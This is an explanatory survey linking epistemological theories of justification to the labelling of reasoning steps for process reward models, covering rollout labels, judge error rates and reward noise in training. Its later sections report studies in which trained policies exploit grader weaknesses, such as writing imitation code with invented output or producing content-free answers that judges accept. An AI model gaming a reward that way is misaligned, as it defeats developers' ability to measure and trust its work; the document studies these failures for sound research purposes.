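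Goldman had already considered a related problem case, in which Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that year are false. They are lying and the memories are accurate, but Jones has every reason to trust his parents and keeps believing his memories anyway. To explain why these beliefs are unjustified, Goldman adds the condition that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available, such as considering evidence they already had, that would have led them to drop it.

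Wallis reports that Goldman uses this condition against BonJour's cases too, sometimes by counting objections that the believer could have worked out. Norman, for example, might have asked himself why he had never noticed any sign of clairvoyance. Wallis thinks this reply looks ad hoc and that the problem is the example itself. Most adults distrust clairvoyance, and if we replace it with an unnamed "process P" that is always right, it is much less obvious that Norman lacks knowledge. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several later reliabilist replies fail and proposes a different account of what undermines Norman's belief.

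A language model can be in a position like Norman's. Suppose it reads a case file, writes only "The cause is low oxygen", and has been right about 98 of the last 100 lakes. Someone who knows this record has a good reason to believe the answer, but that reason comes from the record, not from the step. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends internalism, the view that justification requires access to the basis of a belief, as the highest standard of knowledge. It argues that knowledge people can reflect on explains how human knowledge accumulates, and that reliability alone can't. This seems right for investigations like the one at the lake. If the model cites the missing residue, a chemist can repeat the test with a more sensitive instrument, but a bare verdict gives the chemist no test to repeat.

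Other cases suggest that a belief can be justified even if the process behind it is unreliable. In 1984 Stewart Cohen argued this using what is now called the new evil demon problem. In this thought experiment, a person has experiences just like yours, but a demon produces them, and nearly all of the person's beliefs about the world are false. Perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so simple reliabilism makes those beliefs unjustified, even though the victim reasons exactly as you do and has no sign that anything is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* distinguishes this from Descartes's older problem of how anyone can know that they are not the victim.

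The equivalent for a model is a forged case file. Two copies of the model read identical laboratory reports and write identical steps, but one report is genuine and the other is forged. Conditional reliability deals with part of this problem, because the inference from the report to the cause is equally good in both copies. But Goldman also requires the starting beliefs to be justified. If someone has forged every report in a town, reading those reports is an unreliable way to learn about lakes, so beliefs formed that way don't meet his requirement.

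Reliabilists can respond by measuring reliability outside the demon's world. Goldman discussed the reverse case, a kind demon who makes wishful thinking come true, and considered counting only how a process performs in unmanipulated environments, or only in the actual world. Conee and Feldman quote a similar proposal by William Alston, on which a process is reliable if it would mostly produce true beliefs in the situations people typically encounter. By that measure, the victim's perception is still reliable, and so is the model's reading of the forged report.

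A grader's standard therefore has to specify the circumstances in which a step is judged. A developer who wants to know whether the model reasons well should measure it on ordinary reports, and shouldn't penalize a step because of a forgery the model couldn't have detected. But the town council has to act on the conclusion, so it needs to know how far to trust reports in this town.

### Why reliability matters when the answer is right

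Even if reliability is the right standard for justification, it is not obvious why it matters once a belief is true. *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (Goldman and Olsson, 2009) replies to critics who press this "swamping" argument against simple reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. The critics argue that a reliable origin makes a true belief no better, so knowledge is worth no more than a lucky true belief. Linda Zagzebski compares this to a good espresso, which tastes just as good if it came from an unreliable machine.

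Goldman and Olsson answer that a reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make another tomorrow. If a reliable method has produced one true belief, similar true beliefs are more likely to follow. They call this the conditional probability solution and illustrate it with a driver who relies on a navigation system at two forks in the road. A broken system may be right about the first fork by luck, but it is less likely than a reliable one to be right about the second.

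*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) gives the example of a traveller who relies on a local guide at three junctions. Suppose the guide has just pointed the right way at the first. If the guide guesses between two roads at each junction, the chance of getting both remaining junctions right is 25%. If the guide is right 95% of the time, it is about 90%. The traveller has the same true belief about the first junction in both cases but is much better off with the reliable guide.

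The argument depends on four conditions that usually hold in everyday life: similar problems come up again, the method remains available, the person keeps using it, and it stays reliable in the new cases. A language model in training probably meets the first three better than most people do. Training gives it thousands of similar questions, and after a right answer the update makes whatever it wrote more likely next time. The fourth condition is less certain to hold, since a rule that works for small lakes may fail for rivers.

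This is a good reason to grade the steps even when the answer is known to be right, since a model rewarded for the floating-fish argument will probably reuse it on another lake. The reply is weaker for an isolated question. Olsson grants that a reliable origin may not make a particular belief more valuable, so someone who needs one answer, can check it and will never face the problem again has little reason to grade the steps.

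Goldman favours another reply, that people come to value reliable methods for their own sake. Similarly, people first value good motives because these usually lead to good actions, but later admire a good motive even when nothing comes of it. This might explain why a teacher gives marks for sound working, but it only describes how people assign value and gives no practical reason to train a model the same way.

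### Evidence, inference and implication

Evidentialism is the main alternative to judging a step by the success rate of its kind. In a 1985 paper, Feldman and Conee proposed that a belief is justified for a person at a given time if it fits the evidence that the person has then. A grader following this theory would check whether the case file and the earlier steps together support the new one. The grader wouldn't need the model's track record, which makes evidentialism attractive where records are scarce. The theory also handles the clairvoyant and the demon's victim easily, because Norman has no evidence for his belief, while the victim has as much evidence as anyone.

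But the grader has to decide what evidence the model has. Suppose the case file doesn't say that the pesticide breaks down within three days, but the model would state this correctly if asked. If that fact is part of the model's evidence, a clean test after a week gives little reason to rule out the pesticide. If only the file counts, the step that rules it out may pass. The grader also has to decide when evidence supports a conclusion strongly enough, and may end up relying on success rates to do so. Reliabilists can't simply adopt the evidentialist answer, because, as Conee and Feldman point out, a theory with only two kinds of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would be evidentialism under another name.

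A reasoner can have evidence without using it. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian argued that to infer something, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. By this standard, a grader would look for the connection between the evidence and the conclusion as well as the evidence itself. For the residue step, the grader could check that the model explains why missing residue counts against a pesticide. It could also change the report to show a high reading, let the model continue, and see whether the model still writes that a pesticide is unlikely. If it does, the report was probably not the model's reason.

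Boghossian's requirement has a well-known problem that goes back to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. If taking the premises to support the conclusion just means believing another premise ("these premises support this conclusion"), then the reasoner must also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. So the connection can't always be another sentence, and no finite argument could pass a grader that required a written justification for every link. Goldman raises a related worry about requiring people to have beliefs about where their beliefs come from, since animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs.

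Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) distinguishes good reasoning from following the rules of logic. Rules of implication specify what must be true if other things are true, but not what to believe. Suppose the model believes that a pesticide killed the fish and that any such pesticide would leave residue. These beliefs imply that there is residue. If a careful laboratory finds none, the model should give up one of the two beliefs instead of asserting that there is residue, but logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up.

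Harman also points out that any belief has endless trivial consequences, and that nobody should fill their mind with them. For example, "the fish are dead" implies that the fish are dead or the lake is made of glass. A model that wrote this would make no logical error but would waste the reader's time. So a grader following Harman would ask whether a step follows from what precedes it, whether the model should have revised an earlier claim instead, and whether the conclusion was worth drawing. The last question involves norms of inquiry as well as norms of belief.

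These standards can disagree about a single step. If the model reads that the laboratory found no residue, and then correctly infers from its two beliefs that there must be some, the step passes a check of its logic. It fails under evidentialism, because the model's evidence includes the laboratory report, and it also fails under Harman's approach. It can pass under conditional reliability, since the conclusion is true whenever both beliefs are, but it probably fails under Goldman's full theory, because the model ignored evidence it already had.

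### Where the success rates come from

Reliabilism moves the need for verification from the case at hand to earlier cases. An inference about what killed the fish in this lake can be justified before anyone knows the answer, but someone has to know what killed the fish in other lakes to count how often such an inference led to the truth.

This can still save a lot of work, because a developer can measure how reliable a kind of inference is once, on cases with known results, and use the figure for many new cases. The developer does not always need to know the final answer, either. Someone who knows what "< 0.1" means in a laboratory report can measure how often the model misreads it, even if the cause of the deaths is still unknown.

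The number of cases needed can be large, however. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that inferences from clean residue tests go wrong less than 5% of the time. Even if every case turns out well, this takes 59 independent cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Establishing the same figure separately for slow-decaying and fast-decaying pesticides takes 59 cases of each. This makes the generality problem a practical one, because narrow categories fit the step better than broad ones but have far fewer checked cases.

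The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. Goldman remarks that people mostly assume the success rate they have observed will continue, and in daily life this usually works. The assumption is riskier for a model in training, since each update changes the steps it writes. If the model gets a higher reward for citing laboratory tests, it may start citing irrelevant ones, and a success rate measured before the change will then be too high.

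When people disagree about what counts as good, there may be no success rate to estimate. Suppose a model helping with a best man's speech writes, "The story about the canoe is too cruel for a wedding, so leave it out." A grader could collect a hundred earlier speeches and ask guests which stories were too cruel. But the grader can't count how many of the model's judgements were true unless the guests agree or someone chooses whose opinion to follow.

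## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

When a question has an answer key, a program can label the steps of a solution without anyone reading them. It cuts the solution off after a step and gives the question and the remaining text to a language model, the completer, which writes K continuations. Each continuation that runs to a final answer is called a rollout. The program compares the K answers with the key, then moves to the next step and repeats the process. Each step gets one of two labels:

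soft label = (number of right rollouts) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout is right, and 0 otherwise

If three of eight rollouts are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Math-Shepherd* to build a training set for PRMs. They define a step's quality as its value, meaning its potential to lead to the correct answer. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step. Reinforcement learning with the resulting PRM as the reward raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while using an ORM raised it to 81.8%. They also labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels matched these 86% of the time with four rollouts per step, but less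 often with more rollouts.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs less compute because it looks only for the first error. It starts with a solution that has a wrong answer and samples rollouts from the middle. If any rollout succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, the algorithm samples after step 4 (some rollouts succeed), after step 6 (some succeed) and after step 7 (none do), so step 7 contains the error. With eight rollouts each time, that takes 24 rollouts, while checking the first seven steps in order would take 56. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts and searches them for errors. With the same compute, it produced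 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step.

The binary search can look for the error in the wrong place if every rollout from a sound step happens to fail. Suppose the first four steps are sound, but the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after step 4. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, in which case the algorithm looks for an error among those four steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that estimated success rates of zero are common when there are few rollouts, and that the rate can recover at later steps. It therefore locates the failure at the first step from which the success rate never again exceeds a threshold. This definition is safer, but it requires estimates for the later steps, which the binary search was meant to avoid.

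### How a step gets the wrong label

Suppose a hall has 14 rows of 12 chairs, 9 chairs are broken, and the question is how many people can sit down. The correct answer is 159. A solution begins "14 × 12 = 158", which should be 168. In five of eight rollouts, the completer subtracts 9 from 158 and answers 149. In the other three, it multiplies again, gets 168 and answers 159. The false step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, so a PRM trained on the hard label learns to score the step as correct.

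A completer that is too weak can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers *n* from 1 to 100 make n² + n divisible by 6, and the correct answer is 66. A solution begins "n² + n = n(n + 1) is always even, so it only has to be divisible by 3." This step is correct and useful, but if the completer miscounts the multiples in all eight rollouts, both of its labels are 0.

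Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) sampled rollouts from 1,000 human-labelled steps in PRM800K and found that some of the steps humans had marked wrong still led to right answers. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a PRM trained on such labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), but only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

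More rollouts don't solve the problem. If a rollout from a step succeeds with probability *r*, then, as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out,

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − r)ᴷ

If the completer repairs a false step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of a positive label with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. This fits the falling agreement in Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues also attribute to false positives. If the completer succeeds only 2% of the time after a sound step in a hard problem, that step gets a negative label 85% of the time with eight rollouts, but only 8% of the time with 128. Extra rollouts therefore give positive labels to more sound steps, but also to more false ones. Soft labels don't have this trade-off, but with enough rollouts they settle at 0.10 for the false step and 0.02 for the sound one, so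 the false step scores higher.

### Rollouts, a judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these errors matter by training PRMs on labels from different sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that classified each step as correct or incorrect. For human labels, they used about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, which measures how well it finds the first error, and on best-of-8 selection, where only the final answer counts.

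| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels did best at locating errors, with less than a third as many samples, and worst at selecting answers, while the rollout labels did the reverse.

Much of the gap on ProcessBench comes from the harder problems. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollouts had the highest F1 of the three, 74.0. On the hardest set, its F1 was 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 44.3 for the one trained on human labels. It accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions in that set, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. The completer may have often failed after sound steps in hard problems, so the PRM learned to reject those steps.

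The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both labelled the same solutions, while the human labels covered different solutions written by a different model. However, the judge was a large model, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

The order is reversed for best-of-8 because best-of-8 measures whether the chosen solution's final answer is right, which is also what rollout labels train a PRM to predict. Suppose one of the eight solutions reaches the right answer through a false step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a subtle mistake that no grader notices. A PRM that detects the false step will choose the solution with the wrong answer and lose the point. A PRM that has learned that such steps usually lead to right answers will choose the other solution and gain the point. A PRM can therefore score lower on best-of-8 because it is good at finding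 errors.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that many PRMs mostly score the answer. In four published PRMs, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and a low score on it can decide which solution is chosen, so these PRMs were working much like ORMs.

However, the three PRMs' best-of-8 scores are within one percentage point of each other, and none beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much stronger evidence about the labels.

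The team then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's final models, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

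Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a sound step only adds noise to the PRM's training. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite on their own small test set, where PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels. The two teams used different models, data and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

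The filter drops a solution when the completer and the judge disagree, either because the completer repairs a false step that the judge rejects or because it fails after a sound step that the judge accepts. Value and validity differ in these cases, so the PRM is trained on few of them and has to generalize from cases where the two agree.

### Attempts to remove the noise

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the labels without a judge. They ran four completers on ProcessBench and compared the first error the rollouts indicated with the one people had marked. Rollouts placed the error too early mainly on questions the completer rarely solved. A strong completer placed it too late mainly on questions it usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake but not later ones.

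The completer's success rate on the bare question therefore gives some idea of how far to trust its labels. Ding and colleagues kept only questions with a high enough rate. For the steps just before the apparent error, they also replaced the hard label with a corrected soft one:

corrected label = min(success rate after the step / success rate from the bare question, 1)

If a completer solves a question 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.8 instead of 0.4.

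With 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, their PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. With 197,000 samples from three completers, it scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. The paper also reports a gain of 39.2 points, but this is relative to an untrained model prompted to find errors, so it doesn't measure the effect of cleaning the labels. On the two hardest problem sets, the better PRM still passed only 47.8% and 53.1% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels passed 87.3% and 86.3%. Keeping the questions that the completer can solve gives cleaner labels, but little information about sound reasoning on questions it can't solve.

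Xie and colleagues dealt with the two kinds of error separately. To catch repaired steps, they had a judge read each successful rollout and check whether a later step explicitly corrected the one being labelled. If so, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. In the chairs example, the three rollouts that multiplied again would no longer count in favour of "14 × 12 = 158" if they explicitly corrected it. The judge might miss a rollout that used 168 without mentioning the correction.

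Sound steps with bad labels are harder to catch, because either the step or the completer could have caused a failed rollout. To find them, Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the corrected labels and used it to score its own training data. Where the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process twice with lower thresholds.

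| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired steps corrected | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Corrected, then relabelled by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Here both measures improved, so better error detection doesn't always reduce selection accuracy. But choosing the most common answer was right 75.8% of the time, which leaves the best PRM almost no advantage. The relabelling also assumes that when a PRM's score differs sharply from a label, the label is usually wrong. If the PRM has learned to give low scores to a sound but unusual method because completers fail with it, those scores will confirm the bad labels.

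Steps can also be labelled by the change in the success rate instead of the rate itself. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a step as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. This gave an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. (Both scores are high partly because this PRM writes out an analysis and runs code before it grades a step.) When they required that the rate not fall at all, F1 dropped to 72.3. Sampling error could explain the drop, but so could valid steps that lower the chance of success, like the one about the farmer's spraying in the lake investigation. Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio, with the success rate from the question alone as the baseline. Such ratios partly cancel out the completer's overall strength, but they still measure whether a step is useful rather than whether it is valid.

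### Value under one completer

With a perfect key and unlimited rollouts, the sampling error disappears and the soft label equals Q(s, a), the value of the step under the completer. For the step about n(n + 1), this might be 0.02 with a weak completer and 0.95 with a strong one, even though the step and the key are the same.

A stronger completer doesn't remove the dependence, because it fails less often after sound steps but also repairs more false ones. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter general model matched the human labels 63.1% of the time, and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched 65.5% of the time. Correcting for repaired steps raised accuracy to at most 71.0% across the completers they used.

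*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) accepts this and defines its step score as the probability that the steps so far lead to a right answer. That is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to know which partial solutions are worth finishing, especially if the completer will also finish them. Checking whether a step is valid requires evidence from outside the rollouts, such as a judge's reading of the step or, for the claim about 481, dividing by 13.

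## Sampling continuations when the final grader is a model

Rollout labelling has to determine whether each continuation ended well. Without an answer key, the obvious substitute is a judge model that reads the final answer and accepts or rejects it. The completer still writes K continuations from a step, but the soft label becomes the share that the judge accepts. Judges sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

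### How a judge's errors shrink progress

Let *q* be the true success rate of the rollouts, which is the step's value under the completer. Let *f* be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and *g* its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose for now that the errors are independent and depend only on whether the answer is right. Then

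expected soft label = q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f = f + Jq, where J = 1 − f − g

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A hopeless step gets an average label of *f* instead of 0, and a step that always succeeds gets 1 − *g* instead of 1. The difference between two steps' average labels is *J* times the difference between their values, because *f* cancels out.

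Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. In one, Cai and colleagues tested a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so J is 0.502. If a mistake in a solution cuts the completer's success rate from 0.6 to 0.2, the soft label with this judge falls only from 0.64 to 0.44.

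Smaller drops are harder to detect. If the labels before and after the mistake are p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts needed is proportional to

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This is 2.5 with an answer key and 11.8 with the judge, so the judge requires about 4.7 times as many rollouts. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, that means about 93 rollouts at each point instead of 20.

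The judge's acceptances are least reliable where the completer rarely succeeds. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct, which in the notation here is q(1 − g) / (f + Jq). The table applies this formula to the same judge.

| True success rate | Expected soft label | Accepted rollouts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 96% |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 79% |
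| 0.20 | 0.44 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 12% |

Methods that divide one success rate by another have an additional problem, because *f* doesn't cancel out of a ratio. A step that cuts the true rate from 0.5 to 0.3 has a ratio of 0.6, below the 0.8 that GenPRM requires. With the judge, the labels are 0.59 and 0.49, so the ratio is 0.83 and the step passes.

Someone who knows *f* and *g* can undo the distortion by computing (label − f) / J. The result is right on average, but dividing by J doubles the sampling error when J is about a half. If the judge accepts two of eight rollouts, the corrected success rate is −0.17. Finding *f* and *g* requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

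Other judges do much better. *RIDE* (2025) had GPT-5-mini grade a smaller model's solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the answers. Its precision was 98%, its recall 79% and its accuracy 86%. Together, these figures imply that *f* was about 3%, *g* about 21% and J about 0.76.

### Hard labels fail faster

A positive hard label takes only one accepted rollout. With an answer key, that at least shows that the completer can reach the right answer from the step. With a judge, it doesn't show even that. If a step is hopeless (q = 0), the judge still gives it a positive label with probability

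1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

| False-positive rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 33.6% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Even a judge that wrongly accepts only one bad answer in ten will mark most hopeless steps as good when each step gets eight rollouts, and more rollouts make this worse. This also affects OmegaPRM's binary search, where each check made after a fatal error would then have a 57% chance of sending the search past that error.

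Requiring more acceptances helps only if the judge is fairly good. With the judge from MATH-500, a step with no chance of success gets 2.7 acceptances out of eight on average, and a step with a true success rate of 0.2 gets 3.5, so no threshold reliably separates the two.

### Rollouts that share a mistake

The rollouts from a step all begin with the same text, so whatever misleads the judge in one may well mislead it in the rest. The calculations so far ignore this by treating the judge's errors as independent, which lets averaging over enough rollouts remove the randomness.

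Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured something similar on about 25,000 mathematics questions, with eight solutions to each. The correlation between grading errors on the same question was 0.53. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the number of independent rollouts that K correlated ones are worth is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

So the eight solutions were worth about 1.7 independent ones. At the same correlation ρ, 64 solutions would be worth less than 1.9, and no number would be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.9.

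The checkers were rule-based, and the solutions had only the question in common. Xin also notes that some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the correlation for model judges, but rollouts that also share a partial solution have more opportunity to share an error.

Suppose that in the lake investigation a pesticide killed the fish, but the model writes the step about floating fish. The completer follows the step's rule and ends all eight rollouts with "low oxygen". If the judge also rates the rule as plausible, it accepts all eight, so the soft label is 1 even though the true success rate is 0. The judge's false-positive rate might average only 10% over many case files, but it is 100% for continuations of this step.

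As the number of rollouts grows, a step's label converges to the probability that the judge accepts a continuation from that step. Taking 800 rollouts instead of eight estimates this probability more precisely but doesn't correct the judge's errors. The probability equals the step's value only if the judge is equally hard to fool after every step. This may not hold when a step confidently presents a false claim, because the claim that makes the step wrong may also make the judge more likely to accept what follows.

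### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

To study how such errors affect a policy during training, researchers have mainly corrupted the rewards for whole solutions. The results apply only indirectly to step labels, but they show that the type of error can matter more than its frequency.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is right, while systematic errors also depend on some other property of the question or response, such as format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

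For random errors, J largely determines what happens. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed group relative policy optimization and found that the average advantage of right solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The policy therefore improves if J is positive, stays where it is if J is 0, and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python programs showed the predicted reversal at J = 0. In the theory, a policy trained with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps but eventually reaches the same accuracy. This is a smaller penalty than the 4.7 times as many rollouts above because it describes average progress and leaves out the extra sampling noise.

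Other work suggests that extra training doesn't always make up the loss. Many training runs penalize the model for moving too far from its original version. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this penalty, random reward errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. Estimating the error rates of existing reward models and correcting the updates accordingly raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on grade-school mathematics with two small models. Sampling more solutions per question brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the gap.

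It is also unclear which kind of random error does more harm. In that last study, false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite from Rad and colleagues' Python experiments. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. For hard step labels, false positives are clearly the greater danger, because extra rollouts only add to them.

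In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show that the pattern of random errors matters too. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and measured the average share of tests its programs passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The highest score was 0.900 with correct grades. It fell to 0.891 when they reversed the grades for all solutions to a problem together 10% of the time, and to 0.864 when they reversed each solution's grades separately at the same rate. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so these experiments don't cover a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

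They also replaced the tests with real judges, which read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the highest score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own grades kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so that rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment had one training run per judge and doesn't establish which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline.

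Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced systematic errors. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where the true answer is always known. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after training with different graders.

| Grader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
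| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain programming word | 0.6% |

The two word-based errors had different effects because of what the model did when it used each word. With the polite word, it mostly still did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. With the programming word, it learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues predict a trigger's effect by averaging the advantages that a perfect grader would have given the responses containing it. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

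The grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained models do. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value instead of both, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. The trained models still did worse, probably because training now rewarded them for consistently overestimating or underestimating. The arithmetic task is artificial, though the main pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

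Policies also learn to exploit such weaknesses in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe several studies in which language-model judges accepted responses with no real content. In one, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed because the policy learned on its own to produce such responses.

A systematic error does less harm if the policy can't exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied incomplete program tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems.

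When a fixed completer and a judge label steps, a systematic error biases the labels but doesn't grow, because nothing is being trained yet. It can grow once the labels are used for training. A PRM trained on them learns to favour steps that lead to answers the judge accepts, and a policy trained with that PRM learns to write those steps. If the developer then uses the updated policy as the completer, its rollouts will also contain more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

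### Problems that a better judge doesn't solve

Rollout labelling would have some problems even with a perfect judge, because it assumes that every continuation ends, that it ends in success or failure, and that generating many continuations is practical.

A solution to a mathematics problem ends when it states the answer, but a plan for renovating a school kitchen has no natural endpoint. It could stop after the layout, the budget or the list of suppliers, and its quality depends partly on where it stops. If the completer can stop at any point, the label partly measures how thorough the completer is. If the developer imposes a fixed length, steps that need a long follow-up look worse than they are.

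A model judge can give credit for unfinished work. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge with a strict symbolic checker on 400 answers to mathematics problems. They disagreed on 59, and each time the judge accepted the answer and the checker did not. Some of these answers may be right but written in a form the checker failed to recognize. Still, the paper warns that crediting unfinished work favours any method that produces long partial solutions. In rollout labelling, it would favour steps that lead the completer to write a lot without finishing.

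Quality also comes in degrees, so a step's soft label depends on where the pass mark is set. Suppose a perfect judge marks kitchen plans out of ten. Four rollouts from one step score 6, 6, 6 and 6, and four from another score 9, 9, 3 and 3, so both steps average 6. With a pass mark of 5, the soft labels are 1 and 0.5, and the first step looks better. With a pass mark of 7, they are 0 and 0.5, and the second looks better. Which step is better depends on whether someone can choose among several finished plans or must use the only one they get, which no judge can determine by reading the plans.

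Continuing long tasks also takes a lot of compute. If a report has 40 steps and the completer writes eight rollouts from each, there are 320 continuations. Each covers about half the report on average, so the completer writes as much text as 160 full reports, and the judge has to read 320 full reports. A single step in a long report may also make little difference to the result, and small differences take many rollouts to detect. Detecting a fall in the true success rate from 0.50 to 0.45 takes about 1,560 rollouts at each point with an answer key, and about 6,080 with the judge from MATH-500. Some continuations can't be sampled at all, because they depend on how a supplier or a landlord replies.

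### When the method still works

Rollouts with a judge remain useful if the continuations are short, the results are clearly good or bad, and the judge rarely accepts a wrong result. With eight rollouts, the judge in *RIDE* would give a hopeless step a positive hard label about 21% of the time if its errors were independent. Soft labels are safer, especially for comparing alternative next steps from the same point. If J is positive and the judge is equally easy to mislead after each alternative, the step with the higher true success rate also has the higher expected label.

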